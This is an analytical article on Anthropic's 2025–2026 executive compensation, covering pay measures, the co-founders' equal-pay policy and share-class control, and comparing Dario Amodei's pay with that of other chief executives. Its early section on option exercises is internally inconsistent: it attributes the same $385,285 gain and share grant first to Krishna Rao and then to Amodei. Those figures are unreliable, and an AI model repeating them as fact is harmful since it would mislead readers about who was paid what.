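For RSUs, value at vesting is the measure closest to what an employee would recognize as being paid in stock. By then she has done the work, owns the shares, and generally owes income tax on them. The measure works less well for options, because she still has to decide when to exercise them and the shares may fall before she does. It also assigns pay to the wrong year for judging a board's decisions, since awards that vest in 2026 may have been promised in 2023, when nobody knew what the shares would be worth.

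### Krishna Rao and the gain on exercise

An executive's gain on exercising options is the amount by which the share price that day exceeds the exercise price, multiplied by the number of shares. This gain may have little to do with reported pay. Anthropic hired Krishna Rao as its first chief financial officer in May 2024, according to Contrary Research, and his reported pay for 2025 totaled $720,250. A further $385,285 was reported for options he exercised that year, and the SEC's rules for reporting exercises suggest that this was his gain. If so, and if his reported pay included no new equity, he received about $1.1 million in 2025 from salary, benefits and exercised options together.

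Because Anthropic was private, Amodei may have paid the exercise price and kept the shares rather than taking his $385,285 gain in cash. If he gained $5 a share, he would have received about 77,000 shares, worth $6.4 million at the IPO price. The $385,285 would then be a small, early part of his eventual profit, and the later rise in the shares' value would never appear in the company's pay tables.

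A stock split makes it harder to tell how large Amodei's original award was. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic split its common stock 10-for-1, turning each share into 10 shares worth a tenth as much. Investors in the spring 2026 funding round paid $589.01 for each preferred share, which became convertible into 10 common shares after the split. Lichtenberg's price of $58.90 is adjusted for the split.

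KSL doesn't specify whether the 1.4 million shares it reports for Rao's 2024 grant were counted before or after the split. At $83 a share, the grant would be worth $116 million if they were counted after the split. If they were counted before it, the grant would now cover 14 million shares, worth $1.16 billion. Both values are before subtracting the exercise price.

The timing suggests that the number already reflects the split, since Reuters published its story 19 days afterward and companies normally restate older share counts once a split takes effect. But Reuters may have seen a draft from before September 17, and the size of the award suggests a pre-split number. After the split, 1.4 million shares are only about 0.008% of the company, and half as many as Amodei appears to have received in 2025 alone. That would be a surprisingly small grant for recruiting a chief financial officer,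 since Anthropic's shares were worth even less in 2024. The public reporting does not settle which reading is correct, so any valuation of Rao's options should include both figures.

Measuring pay by gain on exercise requires no pricing model, and for a listed company the gain depends only on two known prices. But the executive chooses the year in which the gain appears. A chief executive who exercises no options for nine years and all of them in the tenth appears to earn very little and then a fortune, even if the board granted the options at a steady pace. An executive who holds only RSUs has no gain on exercise to measure, because RSUs are not exercised.

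### Compensation actually paid

In 2022 the SEC began requiring most listed companies to publish **compensation actually paid** next to the reported total. This measure adjusts the total for changes in the value of the executive's awards. Congress had asked for a comparison between executives' pay and their companies' performance, and grant-date value is a poor basis for one because it doesn't reflect performance after the grant.

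A company starts with the reported total and replaces the grant-date value of the year's new awards with their value at year-end, or on the vesting date if they vested during the year. For awards from earlier years, it adds or subtracts the change in value since the previous year-end. According to the accounting firm Grant Thornton, the company also deducts the previous year-end value of awards that failed to vest and adds any dividends paid on awards before they vested, unless it has already counted them. Pensions have separate adjustments.

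The results can be very different from the reported total. KSL gives both figures for two chief executives in 2025:

| Chief executive | Reported total | Compensation actually paid |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | $10.9 million | $213.9 million |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | $2.1 million | $13.2 million |

Pichai's second figure is almost 20 times his first, and Jassy's is more than six times his. Most of Pichai's reported total was for security, and most of Jassy's was for travel and security, so these totals reflect little of the stock their companies had given them in earlier years. Pichai's extra $203 million partly reflects the rise in value of shares that had not yet vested. Alphabet did not pay him that sum during 2025, and he could still have lost part of it if the shares fell or he left.

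The measure can also be negative. Suppose that in the engineer's second year the shares fall from $25 to $15 and another quarter of her awards vest on the last day. Her 45 unvested RSUs each lose $10, which alone lowers her compensation actually paid by $450. Yet her employer still gives her 15 shares worth $225 that day.

The SEC's measure is most useful for its original purpose, which is to show whether an executive's unvested equity rises and falls with the shares. This matters to shareholders who want their chief executive to share their incentives. It is a poor measure of how much someone received in a given year, although its name suggests otherwise. It also stops tracking an award once it vests, so it is of little use for assessing a founder whose wealth is mostly in shares that vested long ago.

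Anthropic has not published the figure for Amodei, because the requirement applies to the proxy statements that listed companies send their shareholders, not to an S-1. If it had applied in 2025, the figure would have depended heavily on when he received his awards. An award from March, when investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, could have been worth two or three times its grant-date value by December, while the value of one from the autumn might have barely changed.

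The difference should be much larger for 2026, because Anthropic will measure the change from an appraised share price at the end of 2025 to a market price at the end of 2026. If the shares are still near $121 on December 31, Amodei's compensation actually paid will probably be hundreds of millions of dollars, most of it from awards that he can't yet sell.

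## How Anthropic sets its founders' pay, and the awards of 2026

Anthropic's stated policy is to pay its seven co-founders the same amount, whatever jobs they hold. In 2026 it gave Dario and Daniela Amodei about 4.3 million options and restricted stock units (RSUs) each, probably more than either received in 2025. Dario's new RSUs alone were worth about $244 million at the IPO price, and the $17,958,298 reported for 2025 doesn't include them.

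### Equal pay for seven people

A board that considers **internal parity** compares an executive's pay with that of colleagues as well as with what other companies pay for the same job. Usually the comparison only limits how far the chief executive's pay can rise above everyone else's, but Anthropic applies the idea much more strictly to its founders. "We take internal parity into account when determining executive compensation," the company wrote in a passage of the S-1 that Gerut quotes. It added, "Each co-founder is paid equal compensation."

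Amodei once said on a podcast that the founders had initially split the company fairly evenly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

The disclosed figures support the claim of equal pay for the two Amodeis, apart from security costs. The two received the same salary and equity in 2025, and the same raise and new awards in 2026.

The evidence for the other five founders is less direct, because they don't appear in the pay tables. The S-1's ownership table does list them, and it includes shares that a person can acquire within 60 days. Lichtenberg reports that the table shows 2,185,400 options and 639,500 RSUs for each of the seven founders. Gerut infers that the other five received the same awards as the Amodeis. That is very likely right, since seven people negotiating separately would be unlikely to get identical counts.

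Equal pay for the five is still partly an inference, because the counts leave out salaries, benefits and awards that vest after November. For those, the public has only Anthropic's own statement. But a company has good reason to be careful in a registration statement, since investors can sue over material errors.

The policy also depends on whom Anthropic calls a co-founder. Benjamin Mann has been there since the beginning, and the company acknowledges in the S-1 that people often call him one. But Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic does not use the term for him, so the statement about equal pay does not cover him. His stake is not public, and Anthropic did not disclose his pay.

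Robin Ferracone, who founded the pay consultancy Farient Advisors, told Gerut that giving all the founders the same thing is unusual, and that seven founders is a relatively large group. In her experience, such arrangements usually change as awards vest and pay becomes more closely linked to people's positions.

There are already reasons to expect that at Anthropic. The S-1 describes Dario and Daniela as "critical to setting our strategic direction" and difficult to replace, but doesn't say this about the other five founders. A board that believes this could easily justify paying the two more. The founders' jobs also have very different market rates. If Anthropic had to replace its head of interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, it would probably not offer the replacement a chief executive's pay.

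The seven founders have stayed together for more than five years, and equal pay spares them from arguing over whose work is worth more. They also give up little by keeping pay equal, because nearly all of each founder's wealth comes from shares they already own. An extra few million dollars a year would make little difference to the chief executive and might annoy the other six founders.

### The raise and the new awards

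Anthropic gave each Amodei sibling options and RSUs in February 2026. In July, it added more RSUs and doubled each sibling's salary to $1.4 million. The table uses Gerut's rounded counts for one sibling. Each value is the number of awards multiplied by the share price, without subtracting the options' exercise price.

| Award | Number | At $83.00 (IPO price) | At $121.04 (December 3 close) |
|---|---|---|---|
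| Options, February | 1.4 million | $116 million | $169 million |
| RSUs, February | 2.4 million | $199 million | $290 million |
| RSUs, July | 537,000 | $45 million | $65 million |
| **Total** | **4.3 million** | **$360 million** | **$525 million** |

Gerut valued each sibling's awards at about $505 million, assuming Anthropic was worth $2 trillion. At the IPO price, the two sets of RSUs are worth about $244 million.

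The options are harder to value because the press coverage doesn't give their exercise price. It was probably below $58.90, the price in the spring 2026 funding round, which came after the February grant. With an exercise price of $58.90, the gain on the 1.4 million options would be about $34 million at the IPO price. The gain was therefore probably between $34 million and $116 million, which puts the whole 2026 package at $278 million to $360 million.

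If all seven founders received the same awards, they got about 30 million options and RSUs in total, worth $2.5 billion at the IPO price before subtracting exercise prices. That is about 0.2% of the company's fully diluted shares, so the awards reduce other shareholders' stakes only slightly.

The RSUs vest quarterly over several years and depended on both the IPO and the siblings' continued employment. KSL says some of the equity depended on the siblings staying and some on the IPO, which could mean there were separate awards, but Gerut reports that both conditions applied to the RSUs.

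The IPO has now met the first condition, so only the time condition remains. If the 2026 RSUs vested evenly over four years, Amodei would receive about 184,000 shares a quarter, worth $15 million at the IPO price. The first installment seems to have been larger. Each founder was due to receive 639,500 RSUs by late November, worth $53 million at $83 a share, although some may date from 2025.

Amodei's reported total pay for 2026 could be far smaller than the value of the stock he was promised that year. Because the RSUs depended on the IPO, Anthropic could list them in its pay table at little or no grant-date value. SEC rules would then require it to give their full grant-date value in a footnote.

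The raise matters much less than the equity, since it adds $700,000 a year, about 0.3% of the value of the new RSUs at the IPO price. But it widens the gap between Amodei's salary and those of his employees. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior rank, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Amodei's 2025 salary of $654,167 was about 1.6 to 2 times as much. His new salary is about 3.5 to 4.4 times as much, which is the better comparison because the advertised pay is also from 2026. Neither comparison includes equity.

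### The board's role

KSL reports that Anthropic's board granted the Amodeis their 2026 RSUs. Both siblings sit on that board, and Daniela chairs it.

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described the board as it stood in October, shortly before the IPO. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors holding preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to keep the company faithful to its public purpose, had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. A seventh seat, also the trust's to fill, was empty. The chief executive could break a tie, which was possible with six directors.

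If the same six people were in office for the July awards, the Amodeis could have recused themselves and left the decision to four directors who were not founders. Boards usually handle their members' own pay this way, because Delaware courts may otherwise require the directors to show that the pay was fair. The press coverage doesn't report who voted on the awards or whether the tie-breaking power extended to Amodei's own pay.

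A company listed on Nasdaq normally needs a compensation committee of only independent directors, and the chief executive can't be present when the committee discusses or votes on his pay. But a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for electing directors, doesn't need an independent compensation committee, an independent nominating committee or a board with an independent majority. It still needs an independent audit committee.

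Anthropic is a controlled company because the trust's single share of Class T stock elects four of the seven directors. Both Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* give this explanation. It is slightly odd that the trustees' control over the board exempts Anthropic from rules meant to keep boards independent, since the company describes the trustees in the S-1 as independent and financially disinterested.

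Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee. It is unclear whether the company also uses the exemption for pay. KSL describes a safety and risk committee of Narasimhan and Liddell and names Hastings as lead independent director, but the press coverage doesn't describe a compensation committee. Anthropic seems to have enough outside directors to form one that meets the normal Nasdaq standard. If it has formed one, the exemption makes little difference to Dario Amodei's pay.

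### Class F and shareholder votes on pay

Shareholders of most companies have some influence over executive pay. Listed companies must hold an advisory vote on it at least once every three years, and Nasdaq generally requires shareholders to approve new equity plans. At Anthropic, the co-founders can win both kinds of vote by themselves.

They can do this through **Class F stock**, a single share held by the Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Issuing more stock can't dilute that vote. The share has no right to dividends or sale proceeds, so it adds nothing to the founders' pay.

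Each founder has one vote in the LLC, and the majority decides. Reuters reported this on September 29 from its early copy of the prospectus, in a story that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The story also put Amodei's 2025 pay at nearly $18 million, so the figure was public a week before the October 6 article on his pay.

Public shareholders own Class A stock, with one vote per share, and their votes can never exceed 49.9% of the total. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one exception. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders.

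Equal pay makes such a disagreement about pay less likely. If Dario Amodei earned much more than the other six founders, they might reasonably object to another large award for him. When all seven receive the same award, each of them gains from approving it.

The founders' control will last a long time, but not indefinitely. A founder who quits, dies, sells too many shares or commits misconduct that counts as "cause" can lose membership of the LLC. Class F disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining, according to Lichtenberg. Even then, public shareholders won't be able to replace the whole board at once because, KSL reports, the directors will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. This system makes boards less responsive to shareholders on matters such as pay.

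Until then, the directors the trust elects are the main outside check on the founders' pay. They hold a majority of the board's seats, and the founders can't choose them with their 50.1%. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That weakens the check, since the employees work for the founders.

The directors could also find a formal power hard to use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls how OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. A dispute over pay would be much less dramatic, but directors who doubt they could replace a chief executive are in a poor position to bargain with him.

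### What the awards reward

Reporters have described only two conditions on either sibling's pay, the IPO and continued employment, and no goals for safety, public benefit, revenue or profit. They would probably have mentioned a safety target, since one would be unusual for the head of an AI company, but the equity plans filed with the S-1 could contain terms they missed. By contrast, Elon Musk's awards at SpaceX depend on milestones that include a colony on Mars.

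Awards that depend only on time still gain value when the share price rises. If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $40, Amodei's 2026 RSUs would lose about $126 million. If the share price doubled from $83, he would gain $244 million. He therefore has a financial reason to increase the company's value, even when safety might require a decision that lowers it.

The best argument for attaching no further goals is that safety is hard to measure. If the board paid Amodei a bonus for every year without a serious incident, he would have a reason to prevent incidents, but also to classify them as minor or look for them less carefully. A bonus for good results on safety tests would reward choosing easier tests. Revenue is simple to measure, but a revenue target would give him one more reason to release a model early. A formula would also fix in advance how much weight to give each interest that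 Anthropic must balance as a public benefit corporation.

RSUs also have an advantage over options because they keep some value if a safety decision lowers the share price. A chief executive with only options might be tempted to take a large risk to raise the price again. RSUs made up about two-thirds of the Amodeis' 2026 awards by number, which reduces that temptation.

Keeping the founders at the company is a weaker justification for the new awards. Amodei already owned about 240 million shares, so the awards increased his holdings by less than 2%. Courtney Yu of Equilar, a firm that collects data on executive pay, told Reuters that founders who run companies can typically live off the equity they already own and don't take much annual pay. Amodei would also lose his vote in the Founder LLC if he left, and with it his share of control over the company. Another $15 million of stock each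 quarter probably gives him little additional reason to stay.

Amodei's existing holdings also limit what a safety bonus could achieve. A fall from $83 to $40 a share would reduce their value by more than $10 billion. Even a generous safety bonus would be small in comparison, so his judgment and the directors' willingness to overrule him matter far more than the wording of his awards. The awards' lack of a safety goal is therefore less important, but their purpose is also less clear.

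Fore writes that Amodei has worried about a similar problem among his staff, because the company's enormous financial incentives could make it harder to retain people who are committed to its mission. Citing Axios, Fore also reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The founders would have far more to lose in that situation, and the 2026 awards slightly increased the amount.

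The board could tie the awards to safety by letting the directors whom the trust elects cancel unvested RSUs after a serious safety failure, using their own judgment instead of a formula. Nasdaq already requires companies to recover executive pay after an accounting error, but only pay that depends on financial results or the share price, so RSUs that vest over time are exempt. A similar rule for safety would be harder to game than a target. But directors might never be willing to use it, because they would have to take tens of millions of dollars from founders who control most shareholder votes.

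## How the pay compares with that of other chief executives

Reuters placed Amodei's $18 million in "the middle ranks" of executive pay at major technology firms. That is true of the few companies it named, but his pay falls below the middle when Microsoft, Apple and Meta are included. Among chief executives of large American companies in all industries, his pay is almost exactly at the median.

### The companies and the years

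A Reuters story that KSL carried compares Amodei's pay with that of the heads of Oracle, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX. His pay ranks third of the six, near the middle of the group.

The table adds more companies. The Microsoft and Tesla figures come from HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes to $340.1 million*, and the figure for the chipmaker AMD comes from Batish (2026), in *2026 Equilar*. The Apple and Nvidia figures come from those companies' annual proxy statements. Meta's figure is a minimum because it includes only the cost of Mark Zuckerberg's security and private flights.

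| Chief executive | Reported total | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | $158.3 billion | 2025 |
| Clayton Magouyrk, Oracle (co-chief) | $627.5 million | June 2025 to May 2026 |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | $96.5 million | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Tim Cook, Apple | $74.3 million | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Lisa Su, AMD | $55.2 million | 2025 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | $49.9 million | February 2024 to January 2025 |
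| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | at least $25.1 million | 2025 |
| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | **$18.0 million** | **2025** |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | $10.9 million | 2025 |
| Andy Jassy, Amazon | $2.1 million | 2025 |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | $54,080 | 2025 |

Amodei's pay ranks eighth among the eleven entries, or sixth of nine without AMD and Tesla. Among the founders who run Nvidia, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, he ranks third of four. He is never near the top or at the very bottom, but "middle" best describes his place on the list Reuters chose.

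The figures also cover different years, because companies report pay by fiscal year. The Microsoft and Oracle periods in the table overlap only in June 2025. Nvidia's figure is the oldest and mostly covers 2024, though Reuters, which gave no amount, also put Huang ahead of Amodei. A different measure of pay would change the order too. Pichai's "compensation actually paid", which tracks the value of unvested stock, is far above $18 million.

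The table omits Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei's closest rival, because no comparable figure exists for him. The figure usually cited, $76,001, is for 2023 and comes from a tax return that American nonprofits must file, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024). Altman has said he gets paid "whatever the minimum for health insurance is."

That return leaves out equity, as Fortune (2024) pointed out, so its figures can't be compared with an SEC total, in which equity is usually the largest part. The same form shows that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, earned $322,201, more than four times as much as Altman. The missing equity may matter less for Altman than for his colleagues, since *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that he holds none. OpenAI submitted its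 own IPO paperwork in June 2026, but Fortune describes that filing as confidential. A public version would have to report Altman's pay on the same basis as Amodei's.

### Oracle's $627.5 million

Magouyrk's pay is by far the largest in the Reuters comparison, about 35 times Amodei's. Reuters dated it to 2025, but *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (Gerut, 2026) shows that it is his total for Oracle's fiscal 2026, which ended on May 31, 2026. The total of $627.55 million consists of options with a grant-date value of $621.7 million, a $4.9 million cash bonus and a $950,000 salary. The error is small because Oracle granted the options in September 2025. It did so days after promoting him to co-chief executive, so the total is a poor guide to what he will earn in an ordinary year.

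Magouyrk may never get most of his Oracle pay, because it came as options to buy shares at $308, and the shares closed at $137 on September 25, 2026. The price would have to more than double before he could exercise the options at a profit. Oracle acknowledged in its proxy statement that they "had no intrinsic value" at the end of the fiscal year, meaning he would have gained nothing by exercising them that day. They still have some value because the shares could recover. Apart from the options, he received about $5.9 million in salary and bonus, a third of Amodei's total.

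Amodei's awards, by contrast, rose to roughly 17 times their grant-date value by the IPO. A year after the two men received their equity, Amodei could probably have sold his awards for more than the other man could, even though he ranked lower in the pay table.

Even the grant-date value of Oracle's options depends on who calculates it. When the company announced the promotions, Gerut (2025), in *Oracle’s new Gen X and Millennial CEOs get stock options*, reported that the awards to Magouyrk and his co-chief, Mike Sicilia, were worth $350 million together. The later proxy statement gives $870.4 million for the same awards. Oracle treats four options as equal to one share, and on that method the awards to the two men and the co-founder Larry Ellison come to about $400 million instead of $988 million. On either method, Magouyrk would stay ahead of every technology chief in the table except Musk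 at Tesla, so the Reuters ranking holds, but his pay is a very poor guide to what heads of technology companies normally receive.

### Averages and medians

Amodei's $18 million was about 21% below the average pay of chief executives in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large listed American companies. That average was $22.8 million in 2025, up 21% from 2024, according to the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States.

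The average leaves out Musk's $158.3 billion award at Tesla. With Musk included, the AFL-CIO's average is $340.1 million, according to HR Reporter, but almost nobody in the index earned close to that much.

If five chief executives earn $8 million, $12 million, $18 million, $22 million and $30 million, their average pay is $18 million. The median, the amount earned by the person in the middle, is also $18 million. If the highest-paid executive earned $158.3 billion instead of $30 million, the average would jump to about $31.7 billion, but the median would still be $18 million because the same person would be in the middle.

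Even without Musk, another very large pay package skews the average. Shankh Mitra of Welltower, which owns housing for older people, received $821 million by the AFL-CIO's count. Without him as well, the average would be about $21.2 million, so his pay accounts for around two-fifths of the 21% rise.

Equilar calculates median chief executive pay each year with the Associated Press. Batish reports that the median for 2025 was $17.7 million, up 5.9%. Amodei's total was 1.5% above that median. The study covers 337 chief executives with at least two fiscal years in the job whose companies filed proxy statements between January and April 2026. It excludes Microsoft and Oracle because they file later in the year.

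| Benchmark for 2025 | Amount | Amodei's total by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 average, with Musk | $340.1 million | 95% lower |
| S&P 500 median, companies based in California | $24.9 million | 28% lower |
| S&P 500 average, without Musk | $22.8 million | 21% lower |
| S&P 500 median, technology companies | $22.5 million | 20% lower |
| S&P 500 median, all sectors | $17.7 million | 1.5% higher |
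| Average of about 3,700 public companies, without Musk | $8.96 million | 2 times as high |
| Median of about 3,700 public companies | $4.75 million | 3.8 times as high |

The last two figures come from a June report in Fortune (2026) on a much broader group, which includes many small companies. In a second Equilar sample, the 500 largest public companies by revenue, median pay was nearly the same as in the S&P 500. *CEO Pay Trends* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports a median of $17.6 million for women and $16.6 million for men, so the overall median must lie between those amounts, a little below Amodei's pay.

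The technology median is probably the fairest of these benchmarks for Amodei, whose pay was a fifth below it. The match is imperfect because Equilar's technology sector leaves out some companies that people think of as technology. Stock indexes usually put Alphabet and Meta under communication services, where the median was $33.9 million. The companies in the sample were also all publicly traded, while Anthropic was private throughout 2025 and had to value its equity by appraisal.

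The mix of Amodei's pay was also unusual for a chief executive paid close to the median. The Associated Press (2026) lists the median for each part of a chief executive's pay: a $1.3 million salary, a $2.7 million cash bonus, $10.9 million in stock, no options and $310,369 in perks. These don't add up to the median total of $17.7 million because each median is calculated separately. Amodei had half the median salary, apparently no bonus and somewhat more equity. His security and private flights alone cost about nine times the median for perks.

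Without those two items, Amodei's total was about $15.1 million, or 15% below the S&P 500 median, so he is above the median only if the cost of guards counts as pay. The median chief executive has perks too, but removing a few hundred thousand dollars from the benchmark hardly changes the result.

### Musk at both ends of the table

Musk is the hardest chief executive to rank by annual pay because in 2025 he was both the highest-paid and the lowest-paid in the table. His reported total at Tesla was about 2.9 million times his total at SpaceX.

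The Tesla figure is an estimate of an award that Musk has yet to earn, and it includes ten years of possible pay in his income for 2025. The plan, which shareholders approved in November 2025, could give him up to $1 trillion of stock over ten years. Fortune (2026) reported in May that one of the goals is a market value of $8.5 trillion for Tesla, an increase of about 585%. If Musk misses every goal, he gets nothing from the plan.

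Batish, of Equilar, puts Musk's 2025 package at $132.3 billion, $26 billion less than the AFL-CIO's figure. The difference is about the size of an interim stock award that Tesla's board gave Musk in August 2025, so Equilar may have left that award out. Musk ranks first by a huge margin on either figure.

In August, Fortune (2026) repeated the AFL-CIO's finding that Musk's pay was 2,522,203 times that of the median Tesla employee, who earned $57,243. But dividing Musk's published pay of $158.3 billion by $57,243 gives about 2.77 million, so one of the three figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation. The gap is still enormous, but the published figures don't support a ratio precise to seven digits.

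SpaceX paid Musk $54,080, less than the median Tesla employee earned. By that measure Amodei earned 332 times as much as Musk, but the ratio doesn't show that Anthropic treats its chief executive more generously. In the months before its June 2026 IPO, SpaceX granted Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares in two awards, both of which depend on the company's market value. According to KSL, one requires a market value of $7.5 trillion and a Mars colony of 1 million people. The other also requires data centers in space. Gerut puts the awards at $650 billion to $700 billion if Musk meets all the goals.

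Musk's SpaceX award depends on a city on Mars, but even a small chance of receiving it could be worth far more than Amodei's pay. If Musk had a 1% chance of receiving $650 billion, the expected value would be $6.5 billion, about 360 times Amodei's entire reported pay for 2025. The true value to Musk would be lower, since most people would prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payout. SpaceX made the awards in 2026, so none of this is in the 2025 figure.

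Amodei's 2026 awards mainly require him to stay at Anthropic, a much easier condition than the extraordinary results Musk has to achieve. This makes the awards' value less speculative, but it also lets Amodei collect them after doing an ordinary job. A shareholder might reasonably prefer either arrangement, and comparing the annual totals doesn't help in choosing between them.

### Whether $18 million is low for a $2 trillion company

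Courtney Yu, Equilar's director of research, told Reuters that Amodei's pay "seems on the lower end for a company valued at $2 trillion." Yu gave this as a quick impression and did not spell out the reasoning. The argument seems to need three premises:

1. Companies that are worth more usually pay their chief executives more.
2. Anthropic is worth about $2 trillion.
3. The usual pay at companies of that size is well above $18 million.

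Across the whole market, there is good evidence that larger companies pay their chief executives more. The median chief executive in the S&P 500 earned almost four times as much as the median in the group of 3,700 public companies. The link makes sense because a decision that adds 0.1% to a company's value is worth $10 million at a $10 billion company and $2 billion at a $2 trillion one. The larger company's board can therefore afford to pay much more for slightly better judgment.

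Among the largest companies, the link between a company's value and its chief executive's pay is weak. Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were each worth more than $2 trillion at the end of 2025. In the years shown in the table, three of them paid their chief executives more than Anthropic paid Amodei and two paid less. He would rank fourth of six in that group, which is "on the lower end" but hardly an outlier. Oracle reported the largest total of all, though it was worth far less than any of the five. The totals at Alphabet and Amazon are low partly because of timing, since both chief executives hold large amounts of stock from earlier grants.

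The $2 trillion valuation is the weakest part of the argument. Yu was speaking in October 2026 about pay for 2025, when investors' highest valuation of Anthropic was $183 billion, about one-eleventh as much. So the board could not have paid Amodei as the head of a $2 trillion company. Anthropic did not reach $2 trillion at its IPO either.

Amodei's pay still looks low after the date is corrected. AMD was worth roughly $350 billion at the end of 2025 and paid Su $55.2 million. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company worth about $130 billion, paid its chief $99.7 million, according to the AFL-CIO list in HCAMag's *CEO pay surges to 'shameful' high as workers suffer*. Two companies are a tiny sample, and this one is skewed toward well-paid chiefs. But the median technology company in the S&P 500 was worth much less than $183 billion, and its chief still earned more than Amodei. Yu's conclusion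 is therefore probably right, even though the $2 trillion comparison is a bad argument for it.

Whether pay should follow a company's value is a separate question. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $1.5 trillion at the IPO. If Amodei's $18 million had risen in proportion, it would have become almost $440 million in under two years. Some of the growth in valuation reflects his decisions, but much of it came from other employees' work and investors' enthusiasm for AI companies, so it would be strange for a board to treat all of it as a reason to raise his pay.

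A board that pays its chief executive in equity doesn't need to raise the pay as the company grows, because the equity gains value with the company. A grant that is moderate when the company is small will be worth a great deal if the company becomes large.

Yu also told Reuters that founders can live off their shares. If so, a low total for Amodei is normal, and it would be more surprising if the board had tried to match Nadella's pay at Microsoft, since Nadella did not found the company and had to receive his stock as pay.

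Yu also expected that Amodei might get a smaller share of the IPO wealth than other technology chiefs because he has six co-founders. The public filing supports this, since Gerut calculates that each founder holds between 1.4% and 1.5% of the company.

### The argument against high executive pay

Critics of executive pay would object to this comparison. If most chief executives are overpaid, earning about as much as the median one doesn't justify Amodei's pay. Such comparisons may even raise pay, because the median rises each year when boards all aim to pay at or above it.

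In a report quoted by Common Dreams, the AFL-CIO argues that high executive pay adds to economic inequality, gives executives a reason to make short-term decisions that raise their pay but harm the company later, and is "simply unfair" to the workers whose labor produces the profits. The federation calculates that S&P 500 chief executives earned 312 times as much as the typical worker in 2025, up from 285 times in 2024. According to InvestmentNews' *S&P 500 CEO pay hits record $22.8 million* (2026), the federation also sees Musk's Tesla deal changing how other boards think about pay.

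The International Trade Union Confederation and Oxfam studied 1,500 companies in 33 countries and found that chief executives were paid an average of $8.4 million in 2025, up from $5.5 million in 2019, Fortune reported in May. Chief executive pay rose 11% in the last year, while the average worker's pay rose 0.5%.

How fast the gap is growing depends on the measure. Equilar's median ratio of chief executive pay to employee pay was 200 to 1, up from 189 to 1 a year earlier. KSL's *Median pay for CEOs up nearly 6% in 2025* reports that the median employee of an S&P 500 company earned $89,744, up 4.7%, which was more than inflation. By these figures, the gap is growing much more slowly than by those showing a 21% rise for chief executives and flat pay for workers. But both sets of figures support the critics' basic claim that chief executives already earned far more than their employees and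 that their pay grew faster.

Amodei's $17,958,298 is 200 times the pay of that median S&P 500 employee, which is the typical ratio. The gap within Anthropic is probably much narrower. The company hasn't published its median employee's pay, but the ratio would reach 100 to 1 only if that employee earned less than about $180,000, including equity. Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 or more for senior engineers in 2026. Anthropic would therefore probably not be covered by the AFL-CIO's proposal, which according to HR Reporter would make companies with a ratio above 100 to 1 negotiate a union contract.

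A company with few low-paid employees can easily have a low pay ratio. If it hires contractors to do its lower-paid work, or automates that work, its ratio falls even though no low-paid worker earns more. Reuters noted that critics worry the spread of AI could widen the gap between chief executives and workers. If it does, much of the effect will be at Anthropic's customers and won't show up in Anthropic's own pay ratio.

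The argument about short-term decisions applies less clearly to Amodei's 2025 pay, because he had no reported annual bonus and his existing shares mattered far more to him than that year's awards. The inequality argument is much stronger, but it concerns those shares more than the $18 million, since cutting his annual pay to zero would barely have changed how rich he became.

### How the press presented the figure

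On October 6 and 7, several outlets slightly changed the meaning of the Reuters story in their rewrites. Stanciuc wrote in The Next Web that Amodei's "salary" was typical for top executives at big technology companies, citing Magouyrk's $627.5 million as support. But only $654,167 of Amodei's $18 million was salary, and Magouyrk's total was 35 times as large as Amodei's, so it doesn't show that Amodei's pay was typical. The Reuters examples range from $54,080 to $627.5 million, which makes it hard to say what a typical figure would be.

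The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year* (2026) placed him "squarely in the middle" of the industry while "outstripping standard executive baselines," but did not name a baseline. His pay slightly exceeded the S&P 500 median and clearly exceeded that of chief executives at public companies in general, but it did not exceed the S&P 500 average or the technology median. The article also called the prospectus "newly unveiled" almost three weeks before Anthropic made it public.

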